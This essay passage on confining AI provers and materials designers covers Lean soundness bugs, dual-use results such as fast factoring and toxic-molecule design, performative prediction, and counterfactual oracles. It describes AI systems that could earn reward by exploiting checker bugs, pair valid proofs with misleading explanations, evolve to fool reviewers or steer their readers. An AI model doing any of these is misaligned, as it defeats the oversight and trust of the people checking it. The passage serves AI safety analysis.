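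No improvement to the checker can ensure that the formal statement means what people intend. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration that used Lean, warns that Lean offers no guarantee against false statements that its users or their AI tools write. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) gives the example that the software's definition of integer multiplication might not represent integer multiplication. A theorem about "multiplication" could then have a correct proof but mean something quite different from what its readers think.

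Carneiro's design keeps the statement in a separate file that people can read. Otherwise, he points out, the user learns only that something is correct, not what it is. In the final version of Alice's oracle, people know what is being proved because they write the theorem before the AI sees it. But a true theorem that means exactly what they intended can still be harmful, for example if it gives a fast way to break encryption, and proof checkers don't test for harm.

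### When checkers and statements fail

A soundness bug is a fault that lets someone prove a contradiction, from which every statement follows. Such a bug would be very serious for the oracle because the system could get a 1 for any theorem it chose. All 2^100 patterns would then become available, and some would contain lies.

Lean had several such bugs in the summer of 2026. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. A program running there already had more direct ways to defeat the kernel's checks.

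A few days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. The kernel accepted the disproof even though it was invalid. According to the Lean developers' account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction three days later, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report. Lean's notes for September 14 list fixes for three soundness issues that adversarial testing with AI had found.

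*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proving, uses the mathematician Terence Tao's phrase "summer of Lean soundness bugs" to argue that Lean's promise of certainty is false. This seems too harsh for ordinary mathematics, because the bugs are rare, people were looking for them, and the developers fixed them quickly. The bugs matter more with a confined AI. If training rewards it for getting proofs accepted, it can earn that reward by exploiting a bug in the checker instead of finding a valid proof. AI tools have already helped people find such bugs.

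Running the checker separately from the prover helps. Rute (2025) described a tool for cases where one party writes a theorem and an untrusted agent proves it. The tool would confirm that the agent had proved the statement it was given. This closely resembles Alice's arrangement. Lean users can now check possibly dishonest proofs with a tool called comparator, and the bug that Hulin found did not affect it.

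The software around a checker can also fail. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an older Lean bug that let a proof-search command report success when the kernel had not verified a theorem in the ordinary way. The paper recommends that developers use the strictest available checking when they reward AI systems for proofs.

Wrong statements may be harder to catch than bugs, because nothing looks broken. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes using AI agents to build a library of statistical theory, during which three false formal statements survived several rounds of AI review. Each time, the agent kept failing to finish the proof and proposed more and more drastic rewrites, until a person constructed a counterexample. The paper describes a successful proof of the wrong statement as the most dangerous failure in the project, and recommends that people review every statement before anyone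 tries to prove it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Current practice is much closer to Alice's first oracle than to her last. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

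The model wrote these manuscripts for people to read, so it could choose the argument, the emphasis and every sentence. It may also have chosen some of the theorems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of certain questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The company did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much of each question people had specified in advance.

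Not every result went through a checker before reaching readers. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of one sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

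An earlier release came nearer to the ideal. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. The manuscripts ran to 249 pages, but each result came with a formal Lean proof that a machine can re-check, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains. A reader who only wants to know whether the results hold can read the formal statements, run the proofs through Lean and ignore everything else the model wrote, but a mathematician who wants to understand the results has to read some of the rest.

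A Lean proof can be valid even when the readable proof it was translated from is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They took the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and wrote a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn their proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted the result.

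They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the readable proof is wrong. The mismatches matter for limiting outputs because Lean never checked the text people read. A system could pair a perfect formal proof with a misleading explanation, and Lean would still accept the proof.

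OpenAI has also tried restricting who sees the output. In late October it said its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee first wants to be convinced the proof is correct. This limits the number of readers, but any committee member who reads the proof is exposed to everything the model put in it.

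### A proof checker for materials

The materials designer has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, and Kang and Kim argue that none can exist for claims learned from data, because their truth depends on the world rather than on definitions and axioms. A computer can check that a simulation of a proposed crystal predicts high lithium-ion conductivity, but whether a real sample conducts as well depends on how accurately the simulation represents the crystal.

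Even a small error rate matters when the designer proposes many candidates. Suppose 10 of 10,000 proposed materials are good, and the simulation passes all of them along with 1% of the bad ones. About 110 materials will pass, of which only 9% are good. If those materials then go through an equally accurate second test whose errors are unrelated to the first's, about 11 will pass, of which 91% are good. Running the same simulation twice wouldn't help, because it would make the same mistakes. The share of good materials may be lower if the designer trains against the simulation, since it can learn to propose bad materials that the simulation passes.

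The designer's answer is also much longer than a verdict. A crystal's repeating unit with 20 atoms needs 60 coordinates, and at six digits each they can hold nearly 1,200 bits, or about 150 characters of text. Most of this detail has no practical value. Engineers could round the coordinates and use a separate simulation to move the atoms to the nearest stable arrangement, so that physics would determine the last few digits. The designer would still choose the elements and the overall structure, because the laboratory needs that information.

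A laboratory test is better evidence than a simulation, but somebody has to make the material first. A bad material may give off toxic dust before it fails the test, whereas Lean can reject a bad proof before anyone reads it. The test also covers only the properties someone thought to measure, so a sample containing toxic thallium could pass every test of conductivity.

To get closer to Alice's final machine, developers could put an automated laboratory inside the sealed chamber. It would make each material, test it and report only whether it passed. But a factory would need the recipe for a good electrolyte to build batteries with it, so someone would eventually have to take the recipe out of the chamber.

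## What people do with a correct result

A recipe that leaves the sealed chamber may be exactly what the laboratory asked for, producing an electrolyte that conducts as well as the designer predicted. Likewise, the prover's theorem may be true and mean what people intended. In both cases, the system has stayed in its domain and deceived nobody, and any harm comes from what people do with the result.

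### The fusion generator

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, imagines such a case in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. He asks a future language model, GPT-N, for a fusion generator simple enough to build in a garage. The design works as promised, he posts the plans online, and soon the whole world has cheap, clean power. But the generator is also easy to turn into a bomb, which he would have learned from GPT-N if he had thought to ask. With so many people using the design, someone will eventually discover how to convert it, and after that anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

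Some people hope to make AI safer by allowing it only actions that people can undo. Wentworth objects that nobody can undo the sharing of information, and that an AI that can't share information can do very little. Even an oracle acts irreversibly whenever it tells people something new.

Wentworth also thinks people make poor safeguards, because they don't fully understand what they want and can't work out every consequence of a big change. He compares the AI to a table saw, which is safe only if its user is careful. A saw's dangers are fairly obvious, but AI is most valuable on problems too complicated for people, where users are least likely to know what could go wrong. He prefers the approach of saws that stop when they touch skin, because the designers have to foresee the danger only once, while users who rely on care have to get it right every time.

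Suppose one request in 1,000 hides a serious danger that the user overlooks. The chance that 1,000 requests include at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and after 5,000 requests it is over 99%. One commenter objected that accident rates have been falling for centuries as people learn, and might keep falling towards zero. At a steady 0.1 serious mistakes a year, we should expect ten in a century. If the rate starts at 0.1 and halves every year, the expected total never exceeds 0.2. But people mostly learn to prevent accidents by studying earlier ones, so a falling rate depends on the first few accidents being small enough to survive.

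Another commenter suggested letting only the designers use the AI, and having them ask it how to solve alignment. Wentworth agreed that access would have to be restricted, since the AI can give people plans for bombs, but didn't think this was enough. A small group of well-meaning people could ask for a fusion generator and forget to ask the same question. They could also ask for an alignment solution without knowing how to check that it deals with every major problem.

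In a separate exchange, a researcher pointed out that the AI is hardly essential to the story, because a human inventor could spend years on the same generator and make the same mistake. The researcher suggested ordinary remedies, such as compulsory training for inventors, structured interviews and red teams (groups that look for ways an invention could cause harm), but added that neither people nor AIs will ever foresee everything. Wentworth agreed that the AI isn't essential, but he thinks the ability to notice problems should grow with the ability to design things, so machines far beyond human understanding would need equally superhuman checking.

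There was also some doubt that a design alone would be enough. One commenter mentioned a truck driver who had worked out the design of an early atomic bomb from public sources. As another replied, he ended up with a replica because he had no uranium core.

Wentworth's conclusion conflicts with the idea of confinement. He argues that the more complicated the problems an AI can solve, the more it needs its own model of what people want, so that its solutions fit. Without such a model, an AI designing a device has no reason to warn anyone about the bomb. It might still answer a purely physical question, such as how much energy the device could release in a microsecond, but someone would have to think of the question and put it in physical terms.

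One commenter was wary of an AI that infers what people want, because it could be wrong and overconfident, or could manipulate them. The commenter suggested instead an AI that helps only when it believes the user understands the consequences. In the fusion case, it would keep talking with the user until they understood and approved of what the generator would do to society. But this AI would also need a model of humans, because it has to judge what the user understands.

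### From a proof to a broken cipher

All someone needs to use a dangerous theorem is a computer. Suppose mathematicians ask the prover whether a computer can factor large numbers quickly, and it returns a valid proof that there is a program A and a fixed number c such that, for every composite number N with n binary digits, A finds a factor of N in at most n^c steps. If the proof is constructive, it contains A, so anyone who has the proof can extract the program and run it.

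Many websites and digital signatures rely on RSA, a cipher that is secure only if factoring is hard. To set up a key, the owner picks two large primes, p and q, and publishes their product N along with a number e. To send a message m, the sender computes m^e and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. The owner recovers m by raising that remainder to a private power d and again keeping the remainder after dividing by N. The product ed must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), so anyone who knows p and q can find d almost instantly.

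With p = 5 and q = 11, N is 55 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 40. If e is 3, then d can be 27, because 3 × 27 = 81, which is one more than twice 40. The message 2 becomes 2^3 = 8, and 8^27 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. An eavesdropper who sees 55, 3 and 8 only has to factor 55 to find 27 and read the message. A typical real N has about 600 decimal digits, and no publicly known method can factor it on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

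The new theorem might still be harmless in practice. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that the danger to real keys depends on how many steps the method takes. For a key of 2,048 binary digits, an exponent of c = 3 gives about 9 billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds or minutes. With c = 10, a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second could need about 41 million years.

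Provers have recently come much closer to results of this weight. In November 2026, Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) relayed a claim that Anthropic's models had proved a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Леви's Kommersant column, *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*, reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library are fully confident in the code, although people can't yet follow the argument. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* still treats the proof as unverified. The mathematician and Fields Medallist Peter Scholze guessed that breaking public-key cryptography, which includes RSA, is no harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis, according to a remark in The Times relayed by Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este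 pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*.

### What the proof file leaves out

Suppose the developers want to block dangerous proofs with a filter whose only input is the proof file. In 1940 the factoring proof would have been a curiosity, because RSA did not exist. In 2026, with a small enough c, it could expose a large amount of encrypted traffic. By 2040, if everyone has moved to other ciphers, it might be mostly a curiosity again. The file is the same in all three years, so the filter has to return the same result each time, and that result will be wrong in at least one year.

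The developers could instead forbid all theorems about factoring. That ban would rely on a fact about people, that they use RSA, and would still block harmless work. In late November, Google published an AI-produced result on factoring. Mathematicians already had a method that was fast in practice, but they hadn't proved that it would be as fast for every number. Google claims to have rigorously proved that a new method achieves the same speed. Леви notes that the result breaks no real cipher and that nobody had yet checked it independently.

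The ban could also miss a dangerous theorem that never mentions factoring. For example, a fast way to find the length of certain repeating cycles would also give a fast way to factor. When the powers of 7 are divided by 15, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the cycle has length 4. The number halfway through the cycle is 4, and the numbers one below and one above it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. Larger numbers take a little more work, and sometimes 7 has to be replaced with another number. Shor's algorithm, which factors numbers on a quantum computer, works this way. Nobody has proved that breaking RSA requires factoring, either.

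A real case from the same month shows how much can depend on a choice engineers made years earlier. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are two US cryptographic standards meant to resist quantum computers and replace systems such as RSA. Their security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. An unreleased Anthropic model helped find a quantum algorithm that beats every earlier method on some of these problems, once the problems are large enough.

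The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers, examined the result. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards, vastly worse than older attacks. The new algorithm gains its advantage as each component of the lattice gets larger, but the standards fix that size at 256 and add more components for greater security. The same theorem would be more worrying if the designers had enlarged the components instead, and one can't tell from the theorem which choice they made. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, though it isn't clear that this will threaten the standards.

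### Hardy's prediction

In 1940 the English mathematician G. H. Hardy published *A Mathematician's Apology*, a defence of his life's work. Hardy hated war and took comfort in the uselessness of what he called real mathematics, especially number theory. He wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, and that "it seems very unlikely that anyone will do so for many years" (quoted in Skovsmose, 2024, *Hardy's deep sigh*).

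In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a new approach to cryptography that drew on number theory. RSA followed a year later, and armed forces now depend on cryptography. Hardy's "many years" turned out to be fewer than forty for number theory, and only five for relativity if one counts the atomic bombs that the United States dropped in 1945. Skovsmose does count them, although relativity mainly explains where a bomb's energy comes from, and physicists discovered nuclear fission by experiment.

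Hardy knew number theory about as well as anyone alive, but this did not help him predict its uses, because they depended on computers and networks that nobody had built. A prover trained only on mathematics would have even less information for predicting how its results might be used.

### Publishing and holding back

In the year Hardy's book came out, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need, but did not publish the answer. Aaronson thought of them in spring 2026, when Google found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin among other things. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he explains that Google kept its circuit secret and released a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the circuit exists without revealing it.

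This is close to Alice's last oracle, which reveals only that a theorem holds. Aaronson wasn't sure how much it would help, because other groups now know that there is a smaller circuit to look for. One of his readers recalled that in 2017 somebody announced an attack on a conventional cipher without giving the details, and somebody else worked them out within a week. A single verdict can therefore also disclose information that can't be taken back.

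The cryptographers whom Aaronson most respects told him that decades of experience favour publishing. Users who know about a weakness can change their ciphers, but there is no comparable remedy for the garage bomb. Changing ciphers is slow, however. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems set up encryption keys, the end of 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and 2035 to deal with the rest.

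New ciphers also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. Suppose a hospital sends RSA-encrypted records in 2028 that should stay private for twenty years, and a thief stores copies. If a fast factoring method appears in 2033, the thief can read them fifteen years too early, even if the hospital replaced RSA in 2030.

Staying silent about a result also has consequences. In November 2026, rumours spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a fast way to factor. Aaronson had mentioned the rumours in a blog comment, which he later crossed out, and Elon Musk said he had heard from a few people that a laboratory had broken RSA, according to Tom's Hardware. Neither company has announced such a method, and Anthropic's lattice papers turned out to be unrelated to RSA. Anthropic had sent drafts to the US government and outside cryptographers, some of whom had them two weeks before release.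 Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who obtained a copy, later asked why it had been left to people like him to reassure the public, according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026). Whoever approves a release therefore has to consider how people will react to silence, even when the result they fear may not exist.

### A reversed preference

A result has a dual use if people can use it for both good and harm. The best-known example involving AI-designed molecules began with an invitation to a 2021 arms-control conference. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022), a report on the conference, says such invitations often lead speakers to think about how their work could be misused.

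Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had a program that proposed molecules for new drugs and normally avoided toxic ones. For a conference, they set it to favor them instead. In less than six hours the program proposed about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Urbina found the experience surreal because it "wasn't any different from something we had done before." The team published the study in 2022 as a warning.

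Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a recent review, therefore treats the study as evidence of how easily people can redirect a drug-design program, which is worrying even if many of the proposed molecules would have been harmless.

Kumar and Garrabrant expected a flipped sign to do less harm in a technical objective than in one about human preferences. Researchers deliberately flipped a sign in a program for designing molecules, and it produced thousands of possible poisons. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument still partly holds, because they were worried about accidents and about systems that manipulate people, and this case involved neither. But a technical objective can include a prediction of what hurts people, which makes a flipped sign dangerous.

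The study also gives some support to the researcher who recommended ordinary training in foreseeing harm. An invitation to a conference was enough to make the team ask the right question, but only after they had developed the program.

Similar concerns now apply to biology. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) describes models that can already design working proteins not found in nature, and warns that a model which helps develop a treatment for a virus could also help somebody make a virus more dangerous. Somebody still has to make what a model designs, but this is less reassuring than it was, because models increasingly predict results that scientists once had to obtain through trial and error in the laboratory.

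### What a filter has to know

Developers could leave the materials designer ignorant of humans and put a separate filter between it and the laboratory. A filter for human toxicity has to contain facts about human bodies, because toxicity depends on the body as well as the molecule. Theobromine, a substance in chocolate, can kill a dog at a dose that a person of the same weight would tolerate. But the filter doesn't need a human model. The facts it needs are about livers and nerves, and they would be of little use for deceiving an overseer.

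A filter that applied the full legal definition of a chemical weapon would need a human model, because it would have to judge a person's intentions. *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* (2025) explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, considers both what a chemical does to people or animals and what somebody intends to do with it. Some insecticides, for example, are related to nerve agents but have a legitimate use. The treaty also lists specific chemicals, but weapon makers have deliberately designed substances that fall outside the lists, and adding each new substance would help only until somebody invented another.

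For the factoring proof, a filter would need information about which ciphers people use and how soon they could replace them, and some indication of who might exploit the method before then.

Even the toxicity filter carries a risk, because Urbina's program could search for poisons using its existing ability to predict them. A designer with no information about toxicity might propose thallium by accident, but nobody could make it search for poisons this way, since it would have no preference against toxicity to reverse. Keeping the filter in a separate program preserves that protection only if the developers never train the designer on the filter's results, because each rejection would give it a little more information about what harms people.

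## When readers' reactions feed back into the system

People's reactions can shape the designer even if developers keep a filter's results out of its training data. Suppose some chemists find several of its proposals absurd, so the developers scrap that version and build another. Nobody has trained the designer on the chemists' judgement, and it still contains no human model, but the version that eventually reaches the laboratory will be one whose proposals chemists accept.

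### Selecting designs that pass inspection

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant call this feedback outer-loop optimisation. The outer loop is the larger cycle around training, in which people test a system, reject it, debug it and test the result. Over many rounds, this cycle favours designs that fool the reviewers, which weakens Kumar and Garrabrant's own argument that people can independently audit a system with no human model.

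Suppose a team builds 100 versions of the designer, of which 20 are sound, 20 have a flaw that reviewers can't see, and 60 have a flaw they can see. The team repairs those 60 until the reviewers stop objecting. If the repairs cure 40 and only hide the flaw in the other 20, the team ends up with 60 sound versions and 40 with hidden flaws. The reviews have improved the designers overall but doubled the number that could mislead a reviewer.

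Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that models humans, partly because it acts less often. An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit of information, so fifty rounds of review carry at most fifty bits about what reviewers like. A system that tests a million candidate designs on its own model of the reviewers gets a million verdicts before anyone has seen a design. The real gap is probably smaller, since developers also read the reviewers' comments and rewrite the code to address them.

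The outer loop can also pass on tastes that have little to do with a design's quality. If chemists distrust crystals that contain unfamiliar elements, the developers may keep adjusting the designer until it rarely proposes them. Someone studying its proposals could then learn something about chemists, even though the designer has no representation of them.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

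Readers can also influence a system after its release, because they act on what it publishes and the developers then train it on the results. Suppose the materials designer forecasts the chance that some laboratory will synthesise a proposed crystal within a year. If nobody sees the forecast, the chance is 10%. If the developers publish a forecast f, laboratories use it to decide what to try, and the chance becomes

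0.1 + 0.8f.

A forecast of 10% is correct if nobody reads it. Publishing it raises the chance to 18%, so the forecast becomes too low. Publishing a forecast f makes the chance 0.1 + 0.8f, so the only correct published forecast is the solution of f = 0.1 + 0.8f, which is 50%. The crystal is the same in both cases, and the correct forecasts differ only because people read one of them.

If the developers retrain the system each year on the results for many similar crystals, its published forecast will rise from 10% to 18%, then to 24.4% and 29.5%. After 17 rounds of retraining, it will be within one percentage point of 50%. The system doesn't need a model of human behavior for this, because it only has to match how often laboratories made the crystals it rated.

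The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this kind of feedback invalidated economic forecasts. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), which reviews research on the problem, describes how three scholars answered him. They argued that at least one forecast will match the outcome it produces, as long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

If the chance of an outcome does not vary continuously with the published forecast, there may be no forecast that is accurate once published, or several. Suppose laboratories attempt a crystal only if its forecast is at least 50%, so that its chance of being made is 90% at or above that threshold and 10% below it. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would then both be accurate, and the system would determine the crystal's chance by publishing one of them. If laboratories instead avoid crystals that a rival will probably make first, the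 chance might be 90% below the threshold and 10% above it, and no forecast would be accurate.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study this feedback as a machine learning problem. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data the world produces once people act on that model. The model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ). This risk is hard to minimise because changing θ changes both the predictions and the data developers use to judge them.

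Retraining avoids the difficulty by treating the latest data as fixed. Developers find the settings that would have done best on D(θ), release the new model, collect new data and repeat. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two alternating steps in which developers optimise a model and then its release changes the data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining would return the same settings. In the crystal example, the 50% forecast is stable.

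They prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In the crystal example, raising the forecast by one point raises the outcome by 0.8 points, so each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the forecast and the stable value. If raising the forecast by one point raised the outcome by more than a point, retraining would move the forecast away from the stable value.

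A stable forecast can be less accurate than other forecasts. One measure of accuracy is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if a laboratory makes the crystal and 0 if not. The stable forecast, 50%, has an average error of 0.25, the largest of any possible forecast. A forecast of 0% has an average error of 0.10, because laboratories then make the crystal 10% of the time. A forecast of 100% has the same average error, because they then make it 90% of the time. A system that chose its forecasts to minimise this error would therefore publish 0% or 100%, making the laboratories' behaviour easier to predict.

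Perdomo and colleagues give a milder example in which the chance that a coin lands heads depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast is 62.5%. A forecast of 66.7% overstates the chance of heads, which is then 63.3%, but it has a slightly lower average error because it makes the coin a little more predictable. They also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions, but this guarantee is of little use when readers react as strongly as the laboratories do in the crystal example.

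Later work has removed some of the obstacles to accurate forecasting. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that it is always possible to predict social events accurately and efficiently, however people respond to the predictions. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that many common learning methods reach a stable mixture of models, from which developers can pick at random, even if readers' reactions change abruptly as the predictions change. When laboratories avoid their rivals' crystals, for example, developers could publish 49% half the time and 50% the other half, and laboratories would make half of the crystals. However, developers may have to release a great many models before they find a stable mixture.

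Perdomo also shows that accurate predictions of this kind are often undesirable. If the crystal contains thallium, a published forecast of 50% may be accurate, but publishing it makes laboratories five times as likely to produce something toxic.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, argues that this kind of feedback occurs whenever a prediction concerns people. The designer also predicts how well crystals conduct lithium ions. Those predictions don't concern people and can't change the crystals, but they can change which crystals people test. If the designer rates sulfides highly, laboratories will test mostly sulfides, and the developers' next training set will contain few measurements of anything else. Similarly, a prover can't make a false theorem true, but if mathematicians add its proofs to their library, later provers will learn from them.

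### Hidden rewards for changing the readers

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes that a system causes in its own future data. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by learning what its readers like or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. An accuracy score rewards both, though the developers presumably want only the first.

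Such an incentive can exist without affecting what the system learns. If training penalizes only the error on the current forecast, it gives the system no reason to publish a bad forecast now to make a later one easier. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden". *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) relies on a similar property in assuming that a purely predictive model is myopic and doesn't make early predictions worse to help later ones.

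Krueger and colleagues found that this property is easy to break. In one test, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers that averaged zero, so its best prediction was always zero for both. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one number, the other would stop varying in the next round and become much easier to predict. Such a guess added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but reduced the error in the next. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never made such guesses.

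The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often began to make the bad guess. Each learner's own training still scored it the same way, but the copying step favoured learners whose earlier guesses had happened to make their later task easier.

This is an outer loop like the one Kumar and Garrabrant describe, except that an automatic rule replaces the reviewers. The learners failed more often when there were more of them and when copying was more frequent, which fits the view that an outer loop is weaker when it acts less often. A laboratory that compares a few versions of a designer each year applies far less pressure than this experiment did. If it instead automatically tests thousands of versions on live users and keeps the best, it could well reveal incentives that each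 version's training had hidden.

An outer loop isn't always necessary. In another test, defecting increased a learner's immediate reward by 0.5 but reduced its reward in the next round by 1. The researchers trained it to consider only the immediate reward, so it should have learned to defect. In three of five runs with one standard method, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so it wrongly attributed rewards from cooperating in the previous round to cooperating in the current one.

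Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Copying the best recommenders made the service accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The researchers built the simulation so that readers always became more interested in whatever they saw, so it shows that selecting recommenders this way can speed up such a change, but not how strongly real readers would react.

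As a remedy, they tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that other learners would benefit from any change it made. This worked well in the simpler tests but not in the news simulation.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Developers can instead accept that people will act on a system's output, but try to remove any incentive for the system to steer them. *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer.

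After the oracle answers a question, a random draw decides what happens. Usually the operators shut it down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. Occasionally there is an erasure, in which a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer and F is the outcome. I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets its highest expected score by reporting the value it really expects. One such rule is −(F − o)².

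The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer is erased, so its best strategy is to report what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer. For the crystal, that is 10%. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about what the oracle could do otherwise, including that some answer would always persuade people to release it. The oracle would still gain nothing from giving that answer, because its reward is final before anyone reads the answer.

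The 10% forecast still affects its readers. When the operators publish it, the chance rises to 18%, so the forecast is wrong whenever people can use it. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same effect in an experiment with 26 fictional companies. If people saw a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast profit. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. As the oracle learned, its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

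People may want a forecast to fail in this way. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an oracle about future risks, where a useful answer leads people to prevent what it predicts. It also proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. Operators would then presumably not have to hide real answers, but the system would need a good enough model of the world to predict what would happen if nobody read them.

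In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, the oracle learns only when its answer is erased, so the operators lose an answer each time it learns. If erasures happen in 1% of episodes, the operators will need to ask about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. At a rate of 50%, they will need only about 2,000 questions but will lose half the answers. Each crystal forecast would also take a year to score, although the operators could run many at once.

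The design suits a theorem prover better than a materials designer, because a proof checker can score a hidden proof without waiting for anything to happen in the world. Developers could reward the prover on thousands of proofs that nobody will ever read, then give people proofs that earn it no reward. A crystal has to be made and tested before it can be scored, and if nobody sees the proposal, an automated laboratory would have to do this in secret. Armstrong and O'Rourke raise a similar problem for medicine, where an oracle can usefully predict whether a treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment after the oracle's answer is erased.

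After an erasure, operators must also avoid reading a second oracle's answer to the same question. The first oracle might predict that they will read it, and its forecast would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's forecast.

The developers have to define the erasure, which they can do in physical terms by sending the answer to the scoring machine and blocking every other route out. They don't need to describe how anyone thinks, but they do have to know every route by which the answer could reach a reader. The question may still be about people. An oracle that predicts whether chemists will make a crystal can use information about chemists, even if the chemists never see its prediction.

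Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider oracles whose answers people always see. Such oracles are safest with questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it. "Which of these crystals conducts best?" is such a question, but "Which will a laboratory make first?" may not be, because naming a crystal could be enough to get it made first.

### A reward that ends before the door opens

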